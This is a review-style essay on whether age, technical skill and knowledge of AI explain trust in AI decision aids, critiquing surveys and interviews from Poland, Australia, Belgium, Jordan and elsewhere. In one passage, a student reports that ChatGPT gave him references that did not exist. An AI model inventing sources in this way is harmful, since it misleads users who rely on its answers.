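Skill with AI is another possible explanation. EY's *Most Australians use AI at work, but few feel supported by leadership* (2025) put AI proficiency at 46% in Generation Z, 25% in Generation X and 18% among baby boomers. Young Australian workers tend to have less work experience and more skill with AI, and either could make them more likely to prefer its recommendations to their own judgement. To separate the two, a survey would have to compare workers with similar experience but different levels of AI skill.

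### An unusually strong correlation in Poland

*Generative AI use before medical visits*, the Polish survey of social-media users, reports the strongest association between age and trust. Its 1,044 respondents rated their trust in AI from 1 ("do not trust at all") to 5 ("fully trust"). Among the 880 who had used AI for health questions, the correlation between age group and trust was −0.76, where −1 would mean that trust always fell with age.

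| Age group | People who had used AI for health | Average trust (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 138 | 4.09 |
| 25–34 | 267 | 4.21 |
| 35–44 | 221 | 2.91 |
| 45–54 | 128 | 2.52 |
| 55–64 | 93 | 2.17 |
| 65+ | 33 | 1.76 |

The surveys are easier to compare if each age gap is expressed in standard deviations, which measure how much people within a group differ from one another. The Polish respondents aged 25 to 34 scored 2.45 points higher than the oldest group. The standard deviation within each group was about 0.65, so the gap was nearly 3.8 standard deviations. Attitudes rarely depend this closely on age. Gallup and Amplitude reported percentages instead of averages. If trust follows a normal distribution with the same spread in each age group, Gallup's 36% and 15% correspond to a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations, and the 31% and 4% in Amplitude's Australian survey correspond to about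 1.3. The Polish gap is therefore about three times as large as Amplitude's and more than five times as large as Gallup's.

More than half of the decline occurs between the 25–34 and 35–44 age groups. Changes in working memory are unlikely to explain this, because working memory does not drop sharply at 35. Lifetime exposure to technology is not a convincing explanation either, because people in their late thirties also grew up with computers.

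How the researchers recruited respondents could explain some of this. They recruited almost entirely through Instagram, starting with the first author's account, which is mostly about AI and its uses at work. They then asked the owners of 15 other accounts, on subjects such as fashion, cooking and parenting, to share the invitation, and 101 accounts eventually did. If the account about AI attracted young enthusiasts, while accounts about health or family life attracted older people with worries, trust would fall steeply with age in the sample even if it fell only slightly in the population. The researchers could not check this, because every account shared the same link.

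The sample was unusual in that 84% of respondents had used AI for health questions. In the United States, a KFF poll from about the same time found that 32% of adults had done so in the past year. Only 48 of the Polish respondents, or 4.6%, were 65 or over, compared with about a quarter of Polish adults, and all of them had come across the survey on social media and had a Google account. They may have been more favourable to AI than others of their age, which would make the age gap smaller. But the title that respondents saw began "The patient after a chatbot consultation", which may have appealed to older people with complaints about AI.

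When the researchers weighted the answers to match the Polish population, average trust fell from 3.25 to between 2.80 and 2.94, because the older groups counted for more. This weighting made 48 older Instagram users count as a quarter of the sample, but it could not correct for how they differ from older people who don't use Instagram.

In every Polish age group from 35 up, average trust was slightly higher when the researchers included people who had not used AI for health, so these non-users must have trusted it slightly more than users did. This is hard to explain, because people who distrust AI would normally be expected to avoid it, as many of Pew's non-users did.

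The other puzzling result came from a question about whom respondents would trust more if a physician's diagnosis contradicted an earlier suggestion from AI. Ninety-four per cent chose the physician, 6% were undecided and nobody chose the AI. If even 1% of the population favoured the AI, the chance of finding no such person among 1,044 independent respondents would be about 1 in 36,000. The researchers looked for duplicate and careless answers and found few signs of them, but they had no timestamps or device data to rule out automated or repeated responses.

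The survey is therefore decent evidence that the younger people in this sample gave AI higher ratings. It supports the direction of the age gap in the Gallup and Australian polls, but the figure of −0.76 is not a reliable estimate for Poland, let alone for people in general. The age difference also weakens the survey's evidence about skill, because the reported link between digital competency and trust is a simple correlation, and younger people may well have scored higher on both.

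If the answers are genuine, a high trust rating may have little bearing on a decision. Respondents under 35 rated their trust in AI above 4 out of 5 on average, but none would have put it above a doctor. Trust may matter more when no doctor has yet given an opinion. Among people who had used AI before a medical visit, each extra point of trust was associated with 1.9 times the odds of having skipped a visit because the AI suggested it was unnecessary.

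### Reasons older people give

Interviews involve too few people to measure an age gap, but they can show why someone is wary. *Exploring Patient Perspectives on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Flanagan, Spurway and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews held in 2023 with 29 British patients who had two or more long-term conditions, 17 of whom were 70 or older. They were asked about AI that would help a general practitioner and a patient choose treatments together. *Trust Formation in Healthcare AI* (Çelik, Kulla and Stypińska, 2025) describes a one-day workshop in Berlin in 2024, where 12 people aged 68 to 77 tried an app that suggests causes for symptoms and watched videos of AI in hospitals and homes.

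Both groups were probably more interested in AI than most people their age. Few of the patients Flanagan and colleagues invited agreed to take part, and two of the Berlin participants were software developers. Even so, the reasons participants gave rarely amounted to a general dislike of technology.

Many interviewees valued the relationship they already had with a doctor. A 76-year-old man in the British study said that an older person would "want to sit down and talk to someone". One of the Berlin participants trusted a doctor more than the symptom app because the app could only ask questions, whereas a doctor could examine her and measure her blood pressure. In a survey of 1,031 Americans aged 50 and over by AARP, an organisation for older people, 69% were not comfortable sharing personal health information with an AI health tool. The most common reason was that they trusted the doctor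 in the room more than any digital tool.

NORC's follow-up found slightly higher trust in AI among people without regular access to care, as would be expected if attachment to a doctor lowers trust in AI. But an earlier Michigan poll of older adults, described in Becker's Hospital Review's *Older adults don’t trust AI-generated health information*, found lower trust among those who had not had a healthcare visit in the past year. Some people may stay away from doctors because they distrust medical advice in general, and they would probably distrust it from AI too.

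Others would accept AI's advice if a person checked it. One man in Berlin was impressed by how well machines detect cancer in images, but still wanted somebody to confirm the diagnosis. A 65-year-old British patient wanted a second opinion built into the system because "AI is not foolproof". A poll that measures only general trust in AI would not detect this, because such people might give AI a low score and still be happy to follow an AI recommendation that their doctor had approved.

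Privacy came up in both the interviews and the polls, although only a few of the British patients mentioned it. An 82-year-old man thought people might worry about others accessing their information. Such a worry could lower use without lowering trust in the recommendations.

Some participants doubted that the aids would work well for people like them. One participant in Berlin said that an app trained on young people and their illnesses might respond badly to an older person. Others raised the same concern about women, whose heart attacks can have different symptoms from men's, and about people with darker skin. If the training data do underrepresent older people, older users have good reason to trust the app less than younger users do.

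Older participants also saw benefits that younger and healthier people might not. A 75-year-old woman in the British study had received prescriptions written without regard to the medicines she was already taking, and she hoped AI would check for this faster than she could. A 65-year-old woman called the idea of constant monitoring a "comfort blanket". A 41-year-old woman doubted that AI could predict side effects. Several British participants thought younger people would be more comfortable with AI, but only three of the 29 were under 50, so this is mainly older people's opinion of younger people.

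Of the reasons participants gave, lack of practice was closest to the common explanation. A man in Berlin said he lacked the "basic trust" that younger people have from growing up with technology, and he worried about what would happen if the computer crashed. Another participant said that many people first encounter medical AI when they are ill in hospital, which is a bad time to learn about it, and suggested that they become familiar with it at home first. A third compared medical AI to his orthopaedists, whom he had come to trust over ten years of good experiences.

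Practice would probably make older adults more comfortable with AI, but it would not necessarily improve their judgement. Chen, Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Empowerment or disempowerment?*, argue that digitally experienced older adults in China use AI more readily for health advice but are not necessarily better at recognizing when it is wrong. Because they use it more, they may also receive more bad advice.

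## Surveys that measure technical skill and knowledge of AI

Most opinion polls record people's ages but not their skills, so they cannot show whether older people would trust AI more if they knew more about it. Surveys that measure skill or knowledge directly have had conflicting results. People who say they know a lot about AI usually trust it more than others do, but people who score well on tests of AI knowledge are often less keen to use it.

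### Evidence that knowledge and trust go together

The strongest evidence for the common explanation comes from a 47-country survey by Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, which the consulting firm KPMG partly funded. Between November 2024 and January 2025, more than 48,000 people answered online questions about one of four kinds of AI, chosen at random: generative AI, AI for healthcare, AI for hiring and promotion, or AI in general. Of these people, 46% were at least somewhat willing to trust the kind they were asked about, for example by relying on its output or sharing information with it. This willingness is closer to an intention than an attitude. Respondents also rated their own knowledge of AI and reported any training in it, from university courses to informal learning outside work.

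| Group | Willing to trust AI (%) | Moderate or high self-rated knowledge (%) | Any AI training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–34 | 51 | 71 | 56 |
| Aged 35–54 | 48 | 54 | 41 |
| Aged 55+ | 38 | 33 | 20 |
| High income | 69 | 80 | 70 |
| Middle income | 45 | 51 | 38 |
| Low income | 32 | 33 | 18 |
| University education | 52 | 60 | 50 |
| No university education | 39 | 44 | 27 |
| AI training | 60 | 78 | 100 |
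| No AI training | 37 | 36 | 0 |

People with AI training were 23 points more likely to trust AI than people without it, a wider gap than the 13 points between the youngest and oldest groups. Among employees, trust in AI at work correlated at 0.23 to 0.45 with self-rated knowledge, self-rated ability and training, and at 0.46 with how often they used AI at work. A correlation of 0.45 means that one measure accounts for about 20% of the variation in the other, which is a lot for a survey of attitudes.

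Some of the link between knowledge of AI and trust in it may come from differences between countries. In emerging economies such as India and Nigeria, 57% of people were willing to trust AI and 64% claimed at least moderate knowledge of it, compared with 39% and 46% in advanced economies. A sample that combines the two groups of countries could show a correlation even if knowledge and trust were unrelated within each country. The difference between countries remains after controlling for age and education, according to Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, so younger populations do not fully explain it.

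The widest gap in the table is between people with high and low incomes, and knowledge of AI may not be the main reason for it. In Gillespie and colleagues' statistical model of influences on trust, confidence in institutions and existing safeguards had a coefficient of 0.62, while AI literacy, measured mostly by self-ratings and training, had a coefficient of 0.11. Among high earners, 69% thought existing regulation was sufficient, compared with 28% of low earners. High earners may therefore trust AI because they expect governments and companies to manage it well, even if they know little about the technology.

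### Careless use among trained employees

Gillespie and colleagues found that 66% of employees had relied on AI output at work without evaluating it, including 24% who had done so only rarely. This figure does not measure over-reliance, because some of the output may have been right, and checking every trivial answer would waste much of the time that AI saves. The finding that 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI is stronger evidence of a problem, although 25% said this had happened only rarely.

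Among employees with AI training, 63% reported complacent or inappropriate use of AI, compared with 46% of those without training. A difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often people used AI. This category includes uploading company data to public tools and hiding the use of AI from others, as well as accepting output unchecked. Yet trained employees were also more likely to evaluate AI's output and consider its limits most of the time (53% against 40%). The same person could do both, for example by checking most reports carefully but occasionally sending one out unread.

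In the researchers' model of critical engagement, AI literacy predicted more checking (coefficient 0.41) and trust predicted less (−0.24). Among employees with the same knowledge of AI, those who trust it more tend to check its work less. This is a reason not to treat higher trust as a sign of successful training.

### General skill with technology

Knowing about AI is different from being good with technology in general. In *Understanding Older Adults’ Perceptions of AI Use in Financial Decisions*, Allahvirdi, Zahabi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 39 people with an average age of 63, most of them women caring for a family member. They expected people who rated their technology skills highly to have more trust in AI to detect scams and give financial advice, but found no significant link. Self-rated digital literacy did not predict trust either.

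This is weak evidence against the common explanation, because only two participants rated their technology skills as poor, too few for a good comparison with skilled people. In a sample of 39, a simple correlation also has to exceed about 0.32 to be statistically significant, so the survey could easily have missed a link as strong as the weaker ones that Gillespie and colleagues found. Trust varied more clearly with the task, as 64% of participants were likely to trust AI to detect scams but only 30% trusted it to give financial advice.

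Skilled people can also have low trust. *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (Zhou, Hoda and Ling, 2026) surveyed 275 Australians, 94% of whom rated their technology skills as intermediate or advanced. Only 16% had high trust in healthcare AI. While 13% found AI health tools confusing or difficult to use, 63% worried that the tools' errors could put their health at risk. Improving ease of use, which technology acceptance models emphasize, would not remove the main worry of such users.

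### Tests of AI knowledge

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) present the best-known evidence against the common belief that people who know more about AI want to use it more. They first asked four groups, including business students and LinkedIn users, whether this was true, and between 64% and 74% of each group said yes. All 36 executives they surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at customers with higher AI literacy.

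Seven later studies gave mostly the opposite result. The first compared 27 countries. Tully and colleagues measured AI literacy with an index of national AI talent, based on factors such as the number of people in AI jobs and activity on programming websites. They measured receptivity with an Ipsos poll that asked, for example, whether AI products make life easier. Agreement with the favourable statements was about 6 percentage points lower in a country with twice the talent score, or about 4 points lower after controlling for life expectancy, education and income. However, a country can employ many AI engineers while most of its citizens know little about AI, so this comparison is weak evidence about individuals.

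The other six studies tested individuals with multiple-choice questions. One test had 25 questions on topics such as how AI works and where companies use it. The chatbots Claude and ChatGPT wrote the other test's 17 questions to cover a published list of AI competencies. The table shows how receptivity changed with each additional correct answer.

| Study | Participants | Measure of receptivity | Change per correct answer |
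|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 234 undergraduates | Would use AI to write assignments (1–5) | −0.05 |
| 3 | 401 online workers | Had used AI tools in the past six months (1–5) | −0.09 |
| 4 | 1,006 US adults | Preferred AI to a human for five tasks (1–7) | −0.10 |
| 5 | 1,000 online participants | Agreed with favourable statements about AI (1–7) | −0.04 |
| 6 | 1,099 online workers | Preferred AI to a human for 26 tasks (1–7) | −0.05 |
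| 7 | 1,006 consumers | Preferred AI for tasks needing human traits (1–7) | −0.12 |
| 7 | The same study | Preferred AI for tasks not needing human traits (1–7) | +0.08 |

In Study 4, which used a sample chosen to resemble the US population, people who answered ten more questions correctly were about one point less receptive on the seven-point scale. The study's five tasks included inventing a recipe, suggesting what to do on a date and coming up with a funny story. The correlation between knowledge and receptivity, calculated from the published figures, was about −0.32 in Study 4 but only −0.07 in Study 5. Study 5 is the most relevant of the six to trust, because one of its four statements was about trusting companies that use AI. Knowledge explained only about 0.5% of the variation in its results.

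A low score in Study 2 could also reflect a student's principles. Students saw a sample report written by an early version of ChatGPT and said how they would use such a tool for four assignments, from not at all to handing in its text unchanged. A student who knows a lot about AI might refuse to use the tool because she wants to learn to write, even if she thinks the report is excellent.

Study 3 shows most clearly why technical proficiency and AI literacy need separate measures. People who were more ready to adopt new technology in general had used AI more (a correlation of 0.17), while those who scored higher on the AI test had used it less. Yet the two traits were positively correlated (0.27). A single "proficiency" score that combined them could correlate with AI use positively, negatively or not at all, depending on how much weight each trait received.

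### Magic, capability and the kind of task

Tully and colleagues argue that AI seems magical to people who do not understand how it works. Someone who thinks telling a funny story takes a sense of humour may be amazed that a computer can do it, while someone who knows that the computer has learned patterns from millions of texts may be less impressed. In Study 4, people who scored lower on knowledge of AI agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". In Study 5, lower scorers also reported more awe when they thought about AI.

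Seeing AI as magical explains only part of the result in Study 4. It accounts for between −0.01 and −0.03 of the total link of −0.10 points per correct answer. In Study 5, magic and awe account for −0.02 to −0.05, about as much as the whole link of −0.04. These calculations assume that finding AI magical makes people want to use it, but people who like AI for other reasons might describe it as magical because they like it.

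Greater receptivity did not mean a higher opinion of AI's abilities. Participants in Study 5 rated how capable AI was of seven tasks, such as composing a song, driving a car and flying a plane. Those who knew more about AI rated it more capable and were less afraid of its effects on humanity. In a follow-up to Study 6, participants who knew more about AI also considered its use more ethical. Trust in a system's ability can be high while receptivity is low, as when someone believes that AI can write a good wedding speech but still wants the best man to write it.

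In Study 7, Tully and colleagues tested whether the result depends on the task. They randomly gave each person one of two lists of tasks from the same ten fields. In news, for example, one list included writing an opinion piece and the other included checking facts and sources. People with higher AI literacy were less receptive to AI for tasks that seem to need human traits, such as writing the opinion piece, and more receptive to it for the other tasks.

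Many decision aids do work that is more like fact-checking than opinion writing. The second half of Study 7 suggests that if people see choosing a route or checking a prescription for drug interactions as calculation, those who know more about AI will be more willing to accept automated help, as the common explanation predicts. Medical diagnosis is harder to classify. A patient who thinks diagnosis requires empathy and intuition might react to an automated diagnosis as participants reacted to the opinion piece.

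Careless answers could have produced some of this pattern. People who click at random will do badly on the test and give preferences near the middle of the scale. On tasks where attentive people mostly prefer a human, random clickers will seem unusually keen on AI, which would create a negative link between test scores and preference for AI. The link would be positive on tasks where attentive people mostly prefer AI, because random clickers would then seem reluctant to use it. Tully and colleagues screened out the least careful people with attention checks, so carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But such checks do not catch everyone, and 42% of the students in Study 2 failed one, although the result held when those students were excluded.

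All six studies measured what people already knew, so they cannot show that learning about AI makes someone less receptive. Trials of AI training are better evidence on that question. The studies also mostly summarize the link between knowledge and receptiveness as a straight line, which would miss a rise and fall like the one Horowitz and Kahn found.

### Knowledge of statistics and the stakes of a decision

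Knowledge may also affect which decisions people are willing to leave to an algorithm. *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a study of 1,921 people in 20 countries who took a 14-question statistics test. They also read 12 scenarios and rated, from 0 to 5, how likely they would be to trust and recommend the algorithm in each. Six scenarios had low stakes, such as choosing a restaurant or new music, and six had high stakes, such as hiring, court decisions and deciding which patients to treat first.

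People who knew more statistics trusted the algorithms less in high-stakes scenarios and more in low-stakes ones. Some scenarios included a sentence naming the algorithm's method and describing it as working well. In these scenarios, a person with a perfect test score would rate the high-stakes algorithms about 0.6 points lower than a person with no correct answers, and the low-stakes algorithms about 0.6 points higher. These differences would mostly cancel out in an average across all 12 scenarios.

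Removing the sentence about accuracy hardly changed the link in high-stakes scenarios, but in low-stakes scenarios it reduced the advantage of a perfect score from about 0.6 points to 0.25. People who understood statistics may have given more weight to the claim that the algorithm worked well, but only when the stakes were low.

The researchers suggest that statistically literate people see that an algorithm with high average accuracy can still fail badly in individual cases. That is plausible, but the scenarios did not include outcomes, so the lower trust could reflect either good judgement or excessive caution. The results also do not fit neatly with the magic explanation. Knowledgeable people were more favourable to algorithms in scenarios such as choosing music and clothes, which depend on personal taste, and less favourable in scenarios such as braking a self-driving car, which do not.

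The sample is another limitation. The researchers recruited mainly young people, with an average age of 26, through social media, and analysed only the 1,921 of 3,260 participants who gave complete answers. People who gave up during a statistics test probably knew less statistics than those who finished.

### Why self-rated and tested knowledge can disagree

Participants in the same study also rated their familiarity with algorithms, data and AI on a scale from 0 to 5. Unlike a high score on the statistics test, high self-rated familiarity was associated with more trust overall, with trust about 0.55 points higher for each additional point of familiarity. A difference of little more than one point in familiarity was therefore associated with as large a difference in trust as the gap between the lowest and highest possible test scores was in high-stakes scenarios.

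Suppose, for example, that three people rate their knowledge of AI and their trust in it from 1 to 7 and take a 17-question test.

| | Self-rated knowledge | Test score | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast who uses a chatbot every day | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Software engineer | 5 | 15 | 4 |
| Retired teacher who rarely uses AI | 2 | 11 | 3 |

Trust correlates positively with self-rated knowledge of AI (0.89) but negatively with test scores (−0.59). Enthusiasts feel knowledgeable because they use AI all the time, although they know little about how it works. Engineers know AI's weaknesses, and teachers know more about AI than they think.

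Surveys suggest that many people feel competent with AI without knowing much about it. Gillespie and colleagues found that 60% of people believed they could use AI effectively, although only 39% had any training in it. Using AI well does not require a course, but more than a third of people who used social media, facial recognition or virtual assistants did not know that these technologies use AI.

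Self-rated knowledge can also correlate more strongly with trust because some people tend to agree with statements or choose high numbers whatever the question. They will report both high knowledge and high trust, even if neither affects the other. Measuring knowledge with a test that has right and wrong answers avoids this problem.

Two comparisons between countries disagree, perhaps because they used different measures of knowledge. Gillespie and colleagues found that people in emerging economies rated their knowledge higher and trusted AI more. Tully and colleagues found that countries with more AI talent were less receptive to AI. India's many enthusiastic users, for example, could raise its self-rated knowledge without raising the proportion of its people who work as AI specialists. Neither measure shows how much the average citizen knows.

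People who rate their knowledge of AI higher do not always trust it more, however. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, two thirds of them in computer science. Those who said they understood how large language models work rated their trust in ChatGPT at 3.06 out of 5, compared with 3.35 for those who did not or were unsure, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The wording of the question may matter, because Gillespie and colleagues asked people whether they felt informed about AI and had the skills to use it, while Bouyzourn and Birch asked whether they understood how the models work. Feeling able to use a tool may raise people's trust in it, while understanding how it works may make them notice its faults.

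### Whether use builds trust or follows from it

Among the student characteristics in the Edinburgh survey, frequency of use had the strongest link with trust. Students who used ChatGPT more than once a week rated their trust at 3.43 on average, compared with 2.85 for those who used it less. Familiarity with large language models made almost no difference, with averages of 3.21 for highly familiar students and 3.25 for the rest. Familiarity and frequency of use can differ because a student can know ChatGPT well and choose not to use it.

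The link between using AI and trusting it does not show that use builds trust. Use and trust may each strengthen the other, as in Lee and See's loop, and something else, such as a job in which AI works well, may raise both.

Use can also reduce trust. A postgraduate student told Bouyzourn and Birch that he had begun to trust ChatGPT for finding information, until he looked up the references it gave him and found that they did not exist. In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of employees who used AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, while employees' average trust in it fell slightly. Existing users may have discovered its errors. New users may also have been less enthusiastic than earlier ones, in which case average trust could fall without anyone changing their mind.

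Most employees who never used AI at work (58%) said it was not helpful, required or used for their work. Fewer said they did not understand how to use it (14%) or did not trust it (12%). A roofer, for example, might never use a chatbot at work and have no strong opinion about it, so it would be a mistake to treat his lack of use as a sign of low trust or low skill.

Training raises the same problem of cause and effect. People who are interested in AI are more likely to seek out a course, and some of them will have trusted AI before it began. Interest varied with income in Gillespie and colleagues' survey, where 92% of high earners wanted to learn more about AI, compared with 42% of low earners. The 23-point difference in trust between trained and untrained people is therefore probably larger than the effect a course would have on a person chosen at random.

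### Age differences among people with similar skills

If older people trust AI less because they know less about it, the age gap should shrink when researchers compare people with similar knowledge. The figures from Gillespie and colleagues allow a rough estimate for training. In the youngest group, 56% had some AI training, compared with 20% of people aged 55 and over. If training made the same 23-point difference at every age, this would produce an age gap of

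(0.56 − 0.20) × 23 ≈ 8 points.

The actual gap was 13 points, so differences in training could account for more than half of it. This estimate is probably too high, because the 23 points partly reflect other differences between trained and untrained people. Trained people are younger and richer on average, and they are more likely to live in emerging economies, where trust is higher.

The 20-country study found that trust was slightly lower among older participants after controlling for self-rated familiarity, statistics scores, gender and country. Each additional year of age was associated with 0.006 points less trust on a scale from 0 to 5, or about a quarter of a point over 40 years. The study had few older participants, so it provides little evidence about people in their seventies.

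Sönmez (2026), in *Health literacy and attitudes toward clinical AI*, surveyed 354 adults in Istanbul about how well they could find, understand and use health information, and about their attitudes to AI in medicine. People who rated their health literacy higher trusted information from AI more. Age made no significant difference once health literacy, gender and education were held constant. Its standardized coefficient was −0.02, compared with 0.39 for health literacy.

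In Sönmez's Istanbul sample, the youngest group, aged 18 to 24, had the least favourable attitudes to medical AI before any adjustment, averaging 3.15 out of 5, compared with 3.66 among those aged 25 to 34. The youngest group also had the lowest health literacy. Because older participants were not more distrustful, the study does not show that skill explains older people's distrust. It also included only 15 people aged 55 or older, and it measured skill with health information, not with computers. Vordenberg's survey of older Americans showed that self-rated health literacy does not always go with acceptance of AI. A person who understands health information well may welcome medical AI in general and still question a particular piece of advice.

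The age gap would still matter even if differences in skill fully explained it. A coefficient of zero for age would mean that a 75-year-old and a 25-year-old with the same skills have the same trust on average. But most 75-year-olds do not have the same skills as most 25-year-olds, so a hospital that introduced a new aid would still meet more distrust among its older patients.

The gap in AI knowledge between age groups also depends on how researchers measure it. Self-rated knowledge of AI falls steeply with age in Gillespie and colleagues' survey, and confidence in using chatbots does the same in Pew's. In Tully and colleagues' third study, however, test scores were almost unrelated to age, with a correlation of 0.06. The participants did paid tasks online, so the older ones were probably more comfortable with computers than most people their age. At least among people like them, older people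 who rate their knowledge of AI as low may know as much as younger people who rate theirs as high.

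## Surveys and interviews with professionals

Polls of the public mostly cover advice on subjects in which respondents are not experts, such as medicine and finance. Professionals can compare an aid's advice with their own training, and they may be held responsible for the outcome if they follow it. Older professionals also tend to have more experience with the task.

Most surveys of professionals find no clear link between age and trust in decision aids, although many are too small to rule one out. Interviews, however, suggest that junior professionals often welcome the reassurance an aid gives, while senior ones worry that juniors will not notice its mistakes.

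### Ship's officers and a collision-avoidance assistant

For *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues surveyed students and alumni of the Antwerp Maritime Academy between December 2025 and April 2026. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it. About half of these were captains or officers of the watch, who are in charge of navigation during their shift.

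Participants imagined that they were the captain of a ship and that the officer on duty had called them to the bridge too late. Images of an electronic chart and a display of nearby ships showed a close encounter with another vessel. Participants described what they noticed and what they would do. They then saw the same situation with advice from a "maritime assistant", which showed its decision and how much the ship's speed and rudder had counted towards it. A second scenario was harder because it added four ships, a fishing boat and a buoy. After each scenario, participants rated 11 items from the Jian scale, this time from 1 to 5.

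Participants were mildly favourable to the assistant. They typically answered 2 (disagreement) to negative statements, such as that the assistant was deceptive, and 3 (neutral) to positive ones. Average trust hardly differed between the scenarios. Few participants said the assistant had changed what they intended to do, but it gave only correct advice and their own decisions were mostly correct too. The survey therefore provides little evidence about what officers would do if the assistant contradicted them.

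The researchers tested whether technology anxiety and trust differed between five age groups and between five levels of sea experience. The table gives the *p*-values, the probabilities of finding differences at least as large as those observed if the groups did not really differ.

| | Technology anxiety | Trust, simpler scenario | Trust, harder scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.708 | 0.962 | 0.062 |
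| Sea experience | 0.219 | 0.380 | 0.216 |

None of the results is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, but age comes close in the harder scenario (p = 0.062). This does not show that older officers lose trust in an aid when traffic is heavy. The test ranks all participants by trust and checks whether the ranks differ between any of the groups, so the p-value could also be low if only the middle-aged differed from the rest. The researchers also ran four such tests on trust. If the tests were independent and no real differences existed, at least one would still give a p-value of 0.062 or lower about 23% of the time (1 − 0.938⁴).

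### What groups of 10 to 19 people can show

The other results are weak evidence that age makes no difference, because the five age groups had only 10, 17, 10, 10 and 19 members. Suppose that the youngest group, with 10 people, and the oldest, with 19, had exactly the same average trust. The standard error of the difference between them, in standard deviations, would be

√(1/10 + 1/19) ≈ 0.39.

The 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.8 standard deviations in each direction. The true gap among seafarers could then be in either direction, and it could be larger than the gap of about 0.7 standard deviations between American millennials and baby boomers in Gallup's poll on financial advice.

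If trust fell steadily with age, by 0.7 standard deviations from the youngest group to the oldest, a survey with groups of these sizes would find a significant result only about one time in three. Researchers would need about 64 people in each of two age groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between them. The maritime survey is still evidence against a gap as large as the 3.8 standard deviations in the Polish survey of social-media users, because it would almost certainly have detected one that size even with such small groups.

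Jirak and colleagues acknowledge that their data support no robust conclusion about age or sea experience. Yet they also say the results contradict the common assumption that older operators are less open to new technology, which gives too much weight to a null result from so few people.

The survey is even less informative about long experience. Its top category, "more than 72 months" at sea, covered half of those who answered. A captain with seven years of experience was therefore in the same group as one with 35. The results may also be biased because 100 people did not finish the survey. If older officers who dislike technology were especially likely to abandon it, the older officers who finished would resemble their younger colleagues more than older officers in general do.

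### Age and clinicians' acceptance of AI

There is more research on doctors and nurses, but its results on age are inconsistent. *An integrative review on the acceptance of artificial intelligence among healthcare professionals* (2023) covers three studies that tested whether age affected hospital staff's use of AI. Two found no effect. In the third, 55.8% of younger participants and 40.4% of older ones said they would use a system that recognizes pain automatically. That study had 102 participants, so if the two groups were of similar size, the margin of error for the 15-point gap would be about 19 points.

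Results on work experience also conflict. One study in the same review found that staff with less than a year's experience considered a decision-support system easier to use and more useful than their colleagues did. In two other studies, staff with more experience used AI or an electronic triage system more.

Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, reviewed 40 studies of trust in healthcare AI and found only three that discussed age. One of these reported that the trustworthiness of AI mattered more to older clinicians when they decided whether to use it, which does not mean they trusted it less. Only 15 of the 40 studies defined trust, and each defined it differently, so some of the disagreement between them may come from their definitions.

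Larger surveys of doctors have mostly found little difference by age or experience. In *Physicians' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (2025), a survey of 498 physicians, neither age nor years of practice was notably associated with scepticism about AI. *Risk Perception, Acceptance, and Trust of Using AI in Gastroenterology Practice* (2024) compared 69 Asia-Pacific practitioners who had up to ten years of clinical experience with 93 who had more. The two groups had similar trust in AI, but the more experienced practitioners saw less risk in all three uses they considered, perhaps because they felt able to catch its mistakes.

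Cancer doctors in China are the clearest exception. In *Attitudes and perceptions of Chinese oncologists towards artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2024), 89% of the youngest respondents, aged about 30, trusted AI, compared with around half of the whole sample. The published percentages for this age group are consistent with a sample of 28 people, so the 89% is imprecise, but the difference between age groups is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.004).

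Small studies that ask different questions could easily hide a modest age effect, but clinicians do not consistently show a gap as large as public polls suggest. This may be because doctors of all ages use computers every day, so their technical skills vary less with age than the public's do. *Artificial intelligence literacy and associated factors among gastroenterologists in China* (2026) fits this explanation, as doctors aged 40 or under had a median AI-literacy score of 83 and older doctors 81, a difference that was not significant. In the general population, by contrast, self-rated knowledge of AI falls steeply with age.

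### Juniors want reassurance and seniors want checks

People with quite different views of an aid can score the same on a trust questionnaire. For *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other health workers at eight institutions. Some had used AI or similar tools, while others were mainly imagining how the tools would work.

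Junior clinicians were the most enthusiastic, but also the most anxious about the lack of training and guidance. A doctor in the second year of emergency medicine said that new doctors constantly doubt themselves, and liked the idea of a program that would suggest a blood clot in the lung if a doctor might have missed it: "It is like having a silent supervisor." This fits the theory that people rely on an aid when they trust it more than they trust themselves.

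Clinicians with 10 to 20 years of experience were the most ambivalent. They expected AI to save time but worried about relying on it too early. The most senior clinicians made the most detailed criticisms and had the best understanding of what AI could do. An endocrinologist with 22 years of practice was happy for colleagues to use it as a tool, but said to "give it to someone who knows enough to know when it is wrong."

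The boundaries between these career stages are loose. Abu Assab and colleagues describe 10 to 20 years as mid-career but also quote a neurologist with 18 years of practice as a senior clinician. The 22 participants also come from several professions, so each career stage includes only a few people from any one profession. Still, the interviews show that the same person can be both critical of AI and favorable toward it, which a single question about trust would not reveal.

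Designers of apps and websites showed a similar contrast. For *UXer-AI Collaboration Process for Enhancing Trust*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) held one workshop for 27 designers with 6 to 37 years of experience and another for 15 with less than three years. Both groups used tools such as ChatGPT to find problems with Netflix's mobile app, propose solutions and draw a new version.

The senior designers commonly questioned whether the AI's answers were reliable and wanted to check them. Some juniors found the answers persuasive and rated them as highly trustworthy. Others knew that AI can invent facts but found checking tedious. These more sceptical juniors might make the same mistakes as the trusting ones if they don't check the answers.

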